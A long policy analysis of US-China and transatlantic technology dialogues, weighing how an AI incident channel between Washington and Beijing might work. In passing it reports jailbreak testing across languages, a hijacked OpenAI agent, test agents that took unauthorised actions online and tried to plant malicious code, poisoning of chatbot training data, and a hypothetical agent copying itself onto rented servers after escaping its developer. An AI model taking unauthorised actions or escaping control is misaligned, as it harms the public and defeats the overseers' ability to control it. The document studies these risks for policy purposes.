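Chinese military reform is the best explanation for the early decline. Xi was centralising control of hacking and punishing officers who used state resources to earn money on the side, some of them probably by stealing secrets to order. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS told MIT Technology Review (*The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, 2016) that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army. Intrusions fell in 25 other countries as well as in the United States, which supports this explanation because Beijing had not yet promised those countries anything. However, the main reorganisation of China's military hackers came on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

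American pressure fits the dates too. The fall began soon after the indictments of May 2014 and may have been steepest just before the summit. Dark Reading gives a count of 40 for July 2015, and MIT Technology Review gives 10 a month by the beginning of September. If both figures are right, about half of the fall from 70 to 10 took place in roughly two months, as Xi prepared to visit a government that was threatening him with sanctions. Military reform doesn't explain such a sudden drop. FireEye suspected that someone in China wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines during the visit. It also found one group that seemed to have stopped attacking American organisations while continuing to attack others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

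The talks have the weakest claim to credit for the drop in intrusions. Meng's negotiations produced the pledge, but he came because of the sanctions threat, and by then intrusions were already rare. FireEye's chief strategist, Daniel McWhorter, thought that China could accept the agreement because it had "already changed direction". The ministerial dialogue did regularly let American officials tell their counterparts that they were watching. Suzanne Spaulding, who led an American delegation to Beijing in June 2016, said they did so in every conversation. This may have helped keep intrusions rare for a while, though no one can show that it did.

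The pledge was difficult to check. It covered only theft for commercial advantage, and Kimmel points out that neither government trusts the other to judge intent. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies connected with semiconductors, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Navigation software, another target, has both military and commercial uses.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month the United States charged two hackers who it said had worked with China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Some of the hacking had apparently moved there from the army. The Trump administration had replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cyber security, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. By 2018 the two countries were also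 in a trade war, so the end of the dialogue is only one of several possible reasons for the renewed hacking.

### Ten groups across the Atlantic

The United States and the European Union had far less to overcome when they created the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, because they were allies and their officials already spoke often. The council's ten working groups covered subjects including technical standards, supply chains, export controls and the regulation of online platforms. Ministers met six times between September 2021 and April 2024 to review the work.

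The usual example of success is the council's export controls group. Its members had been meeting for several months when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days the United States and the EU announced similar bans on selling advanced technology to Russia. Officials who took part said that knowing each other made this faster, which is believable because the lawyers had already compared their rules. But Britain, Japan and Canada adopted similar controls without belonging to the council, so the United States and the EU would almost certainly have adopted theirs without the group, though perhaps a little later and with more loopholes.

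The council was less useful when the two sides' interests conflicted. In August 2022 the United States passed a law that subsidised electric cars assembled in North America. European governments saw this as discrimination against their manufacturers. The council already had a group on trade problems, but the two sides set up a separate task force for the dispute.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council adopted a joint AI roadmap in December 2022, promising shared terms, cooperation on technical standards, and a way to monitor AI risks. Experts published 65 agreed definitions the following May and an enlarged list in April 2024. The definitions were useful because a company can't show that its system is "robust" in two jurisdictions if each defines the word differently. But the roadmap did not require either side to change its law. The EU later passed its AI Act, a binding regulation, and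 the United States passed nothing similar.

Ministers also promised a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, and that work contributed to the code the Group of 7 published in October 2023. This is probably the council's clearest influence on AI policy, although the Group of 7 had started its own discussions by then.

The council is not publicly known to have met since Trump returned to office in January 2025. US and EU trade officials negotiated that summer's tariff deal outside it. The results that lasted did not need ministers to keep meeting: the list of definitions, the G7 code, and a common standard for charging heavy electric lorries, which manufacturers wanted anyway. The council fits Anne-Marie Slaughter's account of networks of officials fairly well, except that its officials stopped work when their political leaders lost interest.

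### Testing AI together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brings together government bodies that test advanced AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The United States was the first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, the members agreed to work on research, testing methods, common ways to interpret results, and including more countries, but they did not agree to regulate anything.

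The network's main practical work has been three joint tests.

| Test | Led by | What the members tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts and several languages, on one Meta model | Small differences in method can change the results |
| Languages, published June 2025 | Singapore | Safeguards of two models in ten languages | Safeguards are somewhat weaker outside English |
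| AI agents, published July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by models that can use tools | AI models are unreliable judges of whether an agent behaved safely |

In the language test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them harmful requests that a model should refuse. People then judged whether the models' answers were acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that results in every language came within about 10–15% of those in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The method is more useful than the scores, because most of the results come from a single run per language and both models are now old.

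The agent test addressed a problem every institute has. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and reading them all takes people a long time, so testers often ask a second AI model to judge the record. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges with human reviewers across nine languages. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, they classified an agent's task of moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

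In the hacking part of the test, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two models while changing one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of its tools. The choice of hacking test mattered most. If a government reports only that a model solved half of its hacking problems, other governments therefore learn little unless they know which problems it used.

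This knowledge is useful, and some of it would have been hard for one country to get alone, because few institutes have staff who can judge answers in both Kiswahili and Korean. But the members did not share control equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. The same is true of Canada, so a lack of money does not fully explain the division. Either country may have chosen its role. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute knew Kiswahili better than the other institutes did, but it had little control over how the judges worked.

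The United States is not listed as a participant in either test published in 2025. In June of that year, the Trump administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). Some working connection remained, since the hacking test used software that the American centre had written. The United States also stayed in the network.

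In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, for outside organisations that test AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance. The network took 20 months to reach this point. The guide is voluntary, and it is too early to know who will follow it. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still counted only three published joint tests.

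The partnership between the British and American institutes has produced more work on actual products. The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and that autumn jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025, after the change of administration, both were still looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The American centre found a way to take control of an agent that OpenAI had just released, and the company fixed the flaw within one business day. However, the American centre could have found the flaw without a British partner.

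Neither institute can force a company to act on its findings. The British institute has no legal power to demand access to models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that its access before release has been under threat. If companies stopped cooperating, the network's members could still compare methods, but they would have fewer important models to use them on.

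Institutes can also learn from each other without a network. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute set out to change its procedures and published an account of what had happened, which testers in any country, including China, could read.

### Would it have happened anyway?

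McWhorter's remark about the cyber pledge applies to channels in general. If governments create working groups when they are already moving towards an agreement, the groups will often precede agreements without causing them. Isaac Kardon, writing with Huang and colleagues, notes that Beijing resumes military contacts in exchange for progress on other political aims, so the frequency of those contacts would mostly reflect the state of the relationship.

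Such selection can make a useless group look effective. Suppose there are 100 pairs of governments, half with improving relations and half with worsening ones. Improving pairs reach an agreement 40% of the time and worsening pairs 10% of the time, whether or not they have a working group. If 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening pairs set up groups, the 50 pairs with groups will reach 17 agreements and the 50 without will reach 8. The groups seem to double the chance of an agreement, even though they have no effect.

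Selection can also make a useful channel look harmful. Washington and Moscow created their hotline because they had just come close to a nuclear war. If rivals set up channels mainly after a scare, the pairs with channels will have more crises than the pairs without.

Comparing the 2013 climate and cyber groups avoids part of this problem. They involved the same two governments at the same time, so generally warm relations can't explain why one did better. Climate Diplomacy's *How China and U.S. Became Unlikely Partners on Climate* also notes that climate cooperation continued in 2015 while other parts of the relationship were deteriorating. But both governments wanted cleaner energy, whereas on cyber one wanted the hacking to stop and the other denied doing it. The comparison suggests that a working group achieves little when interests conflict, but it can't show how much the climate group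 added where interests overlapped.

Researchers have looked for cases where something other than good relations determines how much contact two countries have. In *The Foreign Service and Foreign Trade* (2007), the economist Andrew Rose compared the exports of 22 large exporting countries to about 200 destinations. Each additional consulate was associated with roughly 6–10% more exports, or $60–100 million a year for a country selling $1 billion of goods to a destination. Governments open consulates where they already trade, so Rose also used features of a destination that attract diplomats but should not affect trade much by themselves, such as how pleasant it is to live in. The association remained, though pleasant countries may also import more.

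In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021), Matt Malis used a better natural experiment. American ambassadors customarily leave a post after about three years, so posts often fall vacant for reasons unrelated to how the two countries are getting on. Malis found that losing an ambassador raised the risk of a militarised dispute with the host country and reduced American exports there. This is some of the best evidence that official contact can matter in itself, at least when the United States is involved.

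An ambassador's work is very different from an AI dialogue. An ambassador lives in the host country, has a staff and deals with every subject, while the officials in a dialogue may meet for two days a year. Malis's result is better evidence for keeping a capable counterpart in place than for holding another meeting. An exchange of views on AI is also unlikely to affect anything as much as an embassy affects trade.

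### When a promise is easy to keep

Even when a working group leads to an agreement and both governments keep it, the agreement may have changed very little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments might keep their treaties because they sign only the ones that ask for little. They were questioning the conclusion of other scholars that punishment was mostly unnecessary, since governments keep most of their treaties even though treaties rarely punish violations.

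They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans what nobody wanted to do has no depth, even though every government will comply with it. Deeper agreements offer larger benefits, but they also give governments more to gain by cheating, so deterring cheating takes a stronger threat.

In a simple invented example, two countries agree to cut their pollution by the same number of units. The cost to each country is the square of the number of units it cuts, so cutting 3 units costs 9. Each unit cut gives the other country a benefit of 10. A country that cheats for a year saves the cost of its own cut and still benefits from the other's. If the other country then abandons the deal, both lose the deal's net benefit.

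| Cut by each country | Saved by cheating for a year | Lost in each year without the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 9 |
| 3 units | 9 | 21 |
| 5 units | 25 | 25 |

With a cut of 1 unit, hardly anyone would cheat, because a cheater would save 1 now but lose 9 next year. With a cut of 5 units, the deal is worth much more to both sides, but a cheater breaks even after one year without it, and a politician who expects to lose the next election might cheat. To deter this, the other side would have to stay out of the deal for longer or add a penalty.

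The cyber pledge looks shallow by this standard. If intrusions had already fallen to about 10 a month, China could keep its promise for a year or two without changing much, and it broke the promise once its circumstances changed. The climate targets were mixed. Trump cancelled the power plant rule that Obama had used to persuade the Chinese, yet Stern says the United States met the rule's goal anyway because the economy was already moving that way. Obama's broader target, a 26–28% cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2025, required more change. By 2024 emissions had fallen only about a fifth, so the United States has almost certainly missed it.

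Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the main opponents of Downs and his co-authors, had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous or they lack the means to comply, and rarely because they have decided to cheat. If so, a working group may help more than a penalty would. A country that can't measure what its steelworks emit, for example, can't keep a promise to limit it. In the climate group's project on emissions data, American officials were teaching Chinese officials how to collect the figures.

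Researchers have tried to separate the two possibilities with data. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that formally accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were more likely to obey it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that most of this apparent effect arose because countries already inclined to obey were the most likely to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then reanalysed the data by comparing similar countries and still found an effect. The question is hard to settle even with decades of data on dozens of countries, and the United States and China have held far too few official talks on AI for anyone to attempt a similar analysis.

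Depth is also a problem when governments choose what to discuss. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already made a statement in Lima, and using AI to repair flaws in freely available software. Six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is tiny, and bad experiences may have made the former officials too pessimistic, but their choices are what Downs and his co-authors would predict. A country that uses the same software as its rival gains from repairing it whether or not the rival helps.

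Bessent's proposal to exchange best practices for testing AI models would also be easy to accept, because the leading American companies already test their models before release. A promise to delay a model that failed those tests would be a much deeper commitment. A company could lose its lead over a foreign competitor, and a government that kept the promise would want to know what would happen to another government that broke it.

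## What would an AI incident channel need in order to work?

The incident channel is separate from the dialogue, which is where Bessent's proposal to exchange methods for testing models belongs. Two months after promising the channel, the American and Chinese governments had published almost nothing about how it would operate. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, assesses it as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to reduce fear and misreading without limiting technology, and notes that it comes with no enforcement or verification. The value of such a measure depends entirely on the messages officials send, so the details of how the channel operates matter more than its announcement.

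In 2024 Ruhl suggested a hotline for civilian and military AI, along with an agreement based on the 1971 one on nuclear accidents. Each government would also notify the other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Ruhl noted that an order of Biden's already required American companies to report such training runs to their own government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 only encourages companies to give the government early access to their models. Under Ruhl's proposal, Washington would now have to notify Beijing of training runs that American companies are no longer required to report to Washington. The September 2026 agreement adopted Ruhl's idea of a line for AI incidents but not the advance notices.

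In the summer of 2026, Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a narrower arrangement, a voluntary alert channel between civilian agencies. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren proposed putting the alerts inside a standing dialogue like the two countries' maritime safety talks. As the September summit closed, Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before their first AI crisis. That is also closer to a standing dialogue than to a hotline.

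| | Ruhl | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Hotline and a signed agreement | Voluntary alert channel | Standing dialogue with expert subgroups |
| Who runs it | Left open; could use existing hotlines | Diplomats, with a technical agency on each side | Appointed representatives, with officials and industry |
| Military AI | Included | Civilian hosts only | Existing defence lines for physical systems; a place for military cyber specialists |
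| What governments would promise | To report incidents and some plans in advance | Nothing enforceable | To agree definitions and procedures, and to review incidents afterwards |

### Who answers, and what can they decide?

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written between the two summits of 2026, both governments have an "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know how to test advanced AI models have little power over them, and most of the officials who do have that power lack the expertise.

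| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government's largest group of model testers | Power to compel a company or stop a release |
| US: National Security Agency | Classified cyber expertise and influence | Suitability for early talks, as an intelligence agency |
| US: National Nuclear Security Administration | Secret tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024 | A role beyond weapons risks |
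| US: Treasury | Trump's mandate to lead the talks | Staff and a background in AI |
| US: State Department | Arms control experience | Model testers |
| China: Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Power to clear AI services for public use | A specialist evaluator of its own for the most advanced risks |
| China: foreign ministry | The job of speaking for China on AI abroad | Rank and technical staff to direct other ministries |
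| China: commerce ministry | Export controls and other trade tools | Independence in sensitive cases |
| China: ministries of state security and public security | Cyber intelligence and enforcement | A specialism in testing advanced models |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links to the institutes that test models | Official authority; the network itself tests nothing |

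China's industry and science ministries and its main planning agency also have a say, as do the White House's science and cyber offices. CAISI has no exact counterpart in Beijing, because CnAISDA is a network of institutions rather than an agency. Chinese officials would also have had trouble finding the best American expert. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

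Asia Society probably overstates Washington's lack of authority over the release of advanced models. It describes such powers as basically non-existent, but also recounts that in June the government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The office that held this power had not been set up to evaluate models.

An incident desk also needs less technical expertise than a regulator does. The staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers can't evaluate a missile, but they know who can, and they pass messages on without asking a minister. Someone on an AI desk would have to understand a technical warning well enough to relay it accurately, and would need standing permission to acknowledge it and wake the right people. The gap Asia Society describes is a bigger problem for the dialogue, where officials have to agree on what a dangerous model is.

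Karson and Koh would handle the gap by pairing the State Department with CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the CAC. They suggest copying the American nuclear centre, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy, but with someone from CAISI as the deputy. They also consider letting the CAC lead on the Chinese side. Its warnings would probably reach the top faster that way, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post on the Party commission above it. But the head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, and American officials might hesitate to send the CAC anything embarrassing.

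Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks, so the governments chose neither arrangement there. If the Treasury and He's staff also run the incident channel, each will need its own fast way to reach people who understand AI models. Neither side has said publicly that it has one.

### What counts as an incident?

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. They would use other channels for clearly hostile acts that have been traced to a state.

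Gomez and colleagues tested how well definitions like this work. They put eight criteria into a flowchart that sorted each incident into one of three outcomes: "escalate" if it needed international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering help would be enough, and "discard" if it needed no international response. Three events led straight to escalation even if nobody had been hurt yet: an AI system helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that anyone can copy to run it), and a developer losing control of an AI system. They then ran ten incidents through the flowchart to see at which step each would have set off an alarm, and on what evidence.

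Gomez and colleagues classed five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Their criteria worked best on sudden events with an obvious link to AI, such as an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. The criteria worked less well on harm that builds up. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have reached the threshold. The researchers got the right answer only by treating the images as one incident. Even then, the harm scored 3 on a five-point scale in several categories and never reached the 4 that the chart required, so the result depended partly on their own judgement. They chose the criteria and the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

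Existing laws have worse gaps, by their account. California's law on advanced AI counts the theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer can see that someone has copied its model but usually can't see what the thief does with it. The law's highest thresholds (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage) are easy to apply but miss many incidents. EU rules for banks use several smaller thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000.

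None of the five escalated incidents clearly belongs in a US-China channel as Karson and Koh define it. Three were campaigns that investigators had linked to China or Russia, and the other two were harms that accumulated over time. The channel is meant for runaway systems and stolen models, which are very rare in this sample. The OpenAI model that got into an Australian government service in June 2026 is a closer fit, though nobody has shown that it required an urgent, large-scale response.

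Excluding state attacks would be hard in practice, because investigators may take weeks to identify who is behind an intrusion, while a warning is useful in the first hours. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly for this reason, and the health regulations likewise require a report whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. If American officials discovered that someone had stolen a leading company's model, China would be among the first suspects, and the officials would have to decide whether to warn Beijing before knowing whether it was responsible.

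The two governments may also disagree about which events are serious. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might treat a model that helped people organise protests as an emergency, while American officials would call it free speech. It would be easier to start with events that both governments fear. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September talks establish a way of defining urgent safety concerns. China's national cybersecurity standards committee already has a framework for grading AI risks, including weapons misuse and loss of control, which it updated in September 2025. American negotiators could compare their own list with it.

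### What should a message contain, and how soon?

A useful first message could be very short. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent. The American desk might give the time, report that the agent is copying itself to rented servers in three countries, and say that the company is closing its accounts. It would then ask China to have its cloud companies suspend a list of addresses. The Chinese desk could act on this without knowing the company's name or how the agent escaped, the two things the Americans would most want to withhold.

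Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and keep out accusations and intelligence. They suggest building a shared form from existing ones, including the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the categories of the public AI Incident Database. The form should also record how confident the sender is. Gomez and colleagues attach a confidence level to the claim that AI caused an incident, because this is often unclear at first. A sender who suspects an AI agent but can't rule out a person can still give a useful warning.

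Speed matters more for some incidents than for others. A hypothetical AI system that doubled its number of copies every four hours would go from 1 copy to 64 in a day. In three days, the longest the health regulations allow for assessing and reporting an outbreak, it would reach about 262,000 if it could find enough computers. The existing US-China defence line would be little better, because it requires 48 hours' notice. A message within an hour or two might still be useful, but the sender would know very little by then.

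Early messages about an incident will often be wrong, and the channel's rules should allow for this. Officials who get into trouble for a false alarm will wait for certainty next time. A short first notice followed by corrections would therefore work better than one polished report, although it goes against the habits of nearly every foreign ministry.

### What does the receiver do next?

At a minimum, the office that receives a message should confirm receipt and pass it to someone who can act on it. In their 1963 hotline agreement, Washington and Moscow promised only prompt delivery, which was enough because the message went to a leader who could decide for himself. With an AI warning, the person who can act may be a technician at a cloud company whom the head of government doesn't know.

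The three outcomes that Gomez and colleagues use could also serve as instructions. An "escalate" message would require both sides to put technical staff on a call. An "alert" would be a request for the receiver to check its own systems and reply if it found the same fault. A government could then use an alert to share a near miss without seeming to demand emergency action.

The receiver could also misuse what it learned. If the United States notified China that an American AI system had entered hospital computers through a certain flaw, Chinese intelligence would learn that the flaw exists and that some hospitals have it. China would run the same risk by notifying the United States. The two governments could promise to use such information only for defence, but neither could tell whether the other kept the promise. Senders will probably withhold the most useful technical details, at least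 until they have repaired the flaw.

Godek and Elmgren include consultation and review after an incident, as naval officers do in the maritime talks. A review could establish whether the warning reached the right people and what they did with it. It would also give the two sides a reason to keep records.

### How can anyone check a claim?

The best evidence for a claim about an incident is evidence the receiving government can collect itself. If the US government says an American company's AI agent is attacking servers at certain addresses in China, Chinese engineers can inspect those servers, but they can't look inside the company to find out whether someone ordered the attack.

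Even if the sender is willing to share the system's logs, the receiver might not trust them, because a capable attacker could forge them. A partial remedy is to send a cryptographic hash of the logs immediately. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the sender later hands over the logs, the receiver can confirm that nobody has altered them since the hash was sent. The logs could still have been forged before then, but a dishonest sender would have had much less time to do it.

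Inspecting the model would be more informative but much less acceptable. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers think they need access to a system to judge its safety, and that Washington can easily read this as a request for American technology. To Beijing, close work between the US government and its AI companies looks like those companies merging with the security services. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. That seems achievable for warnings the receiver can check for itself, but much less likely for claims about what a company's engineers intended.

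### How do governments keep the line working?

An AI incident channel needs tests that reach the people who would act on a warning. A test could use an invented incident and measure how long the warning takes to reach an engineer at a Chinese AI company and how long the answer takes to come back. A reply within a minute from a duty officer in Beijing would show only that the two governments can reach each other. The first few results would probably be embarrassing, so the governments might agree not to publish them.

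Regular use also keeps staff in practice. Karson and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies to keep the channel "operationally warm". ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests a working group that starts by sharing low-stakes information and builds up to closer cooperation. The desks could start with incidents that are already public, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. They would learn each other's vocabulary, and each would find out whether the other reads its messages.

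Practice may not protect a channel from politics. Karson and Koh recommend using civilian agencies because military contacts seem especially easy to disrupt, but China's retaliation for Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan disrupted civilian cooperation too. Their better argument is that a channel is safest when both governments are about equally worried, since neither can then demand concessions for taking part. They see some signs of such worry in China. Xi has spoken of the danger of losing control of technology, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

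For the channel to work, governments would still have to be more worried about AI than angry about some other dispute when an incident happens. One simple safeguard would be to write into the agreement that the incident desk stays open when other talks stop. A government could ignore the clause, but it would be breaking a promise.

### How does a company's knowledge get there?

The company that made a model will often know about a problem first. Anthropic, for example, detected and disrupted the espionage campaign that used Claude. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which the developer can see the hazard but has the least reason to report it and often can't see the resulting harm. They conclude that reporting should be mandatory.

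Incident reporting is not mandatory for the American companies that matter most, except in the cases that state laws cover. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are all voluntary. A company that has just lost control of an agent may want to spend the first day with its lawyers. It may also worry that its report to CAISI will be passed to Beijing with its name attached, and that its Chinese competitors will benefit from reading it. Removing the name would help a little, but there are so few leading American companies that a Chinese engineer could often guess which one it was.

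Aviation, which Gomez and colleagues mention, is a better model. International rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, so that airlines and pilots have less to fear from telling the truth. A law could protect a company that reports an AI incident to the government within a few hours and penalise one that hides it. Neither the June 2026 order nor the September agreement is known to do this.

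China's government can command its companies more easily, but it isn't clear that information moves any faster there. Asia Society thinks CnAISDA gets on well with China's leading laboratories, but sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with them as CAISI does with American ones. Some good Chinese testers are also awkward partners for the United States, which has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist.

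Godek and Elmgren would give industry representatives a place in the dialogue's subgroups, which is sensible for agreeing on definitions. In an emergency, the American desk would only need a current list of people at each company who could shut down a system at any hour.

AI companies won't see every incident. A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites tried to get propaganda into the data that AI models learn from, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its stories about a third of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors exposed the operation, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that company data would have done so, even if all the companies had pooled it.

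### The ship that was not carrying a bomb programme

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. An analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

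The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot about the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination, as AFP noted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account relies on anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong, since a boarding might have led only to a furious protest.

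No channel could have helped while the analyst was working, because nobody knew anything was wrong. The obvious remedy was to check the chatbot's answer before the report went out. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports officials' complaints that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, so a single rule would be hard to enforce.

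Once the report was circulating, an American officer could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but would have used a military line or the embassy rather than an AI channel, because the report looked like ordinary intelligence. The analyst had used AI a second time to put the finding into the standard format, according to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter summary of the CNN story. Asking would have alerted the crew, who could have thrown the cargo overboard, and might have revealed how the Americans were watching the ship. China would have denied carrying nuclear components whether it was or not. To prove that it wasn't, Beijing would have had to disclose the cargo and the buyer, and perhaps let foreigners open containers.

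The United States and China have had this argument before. In 1993 the US government said a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it at a high level, but the Americans did not believe it. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks. The two governments were in touch throughout, but the question was settled only when Saudi officials, with American advisers, searched the ship in the port of Dammam and found no such chemicals.

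In 2026 the Chinese might have been the ones to call, if they had noticed the aircraft. They would have wanted to speak to a military officer who knew about the operation, and asking would have revealed how closely they were tracking American planes. An honest answer about the suspected cargo might have helped, because a Chinese official could have insisted that the suspicion was wrong, which might have led someone to recheck the report sooner.

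After officials called off the boarding, there was an AI incident to report, but proposals differ on whether it belonged in an AI channel. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, it would probably count as a near miss and rate an "alert", unless the rules excluded military systems. Ruhl's hotline would cover it, while Godek and Elmgren leave physical military matters to the existing defence lines. Bessent's version covers each country's own models, so the answer might depend on who had made the chatbot.

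Washington had little reason to send a message. If the Chinese had noticed nothing, telling them would have started a quarrel over a boarding that never happened and revealed that American analysts were trusting chatbots with questions like this. The United States is not known to have told Beijing before CNN published the story, two days before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York.

A channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. An American general would have needed to reach a Chinese one within minutes to say that the troops had acted on a false report and were leaving. Beijing would have wanted proof that this was a mistake. The best proof was the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, but by Brittiney V's account it drew on classified signals intelligence, so the Americans would almost certainly have refused to share it. Without it, Beijing would have doubted that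 a chatbot was to blame, just as it doubted the American explanation for bombing its embassy in Belgrade. Withdrawing the troops quickly would probably have persuaded the Chinese more than anything the general could say.

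## Is agreeing on a channel an achievement, a substitute or a concession?

The credit the two governments deserve for their September agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel depends partly on what else they could have done. Commentators tend to see the talks as an achievement, a substitute for something better, or a concession to a rival, and some see them as more than one of these. Kimmel, for instance, supports the talks but also sets out much of the case against them.

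### Contact first

The first argument for calling a channel an achievement is that governments can't easily settle who should call whom once an incident has begun. Just before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese opinion by the newsletter AI Safety in China. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for that purpose.

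Supporters also doubt that a much bigger agreement was possible. The day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing and testing advanced AI, with technical means of verifying it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). The summit ended without one. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Given Trump's view, a way for the two governments to warn each other about accidents may have been the most that was achievable.

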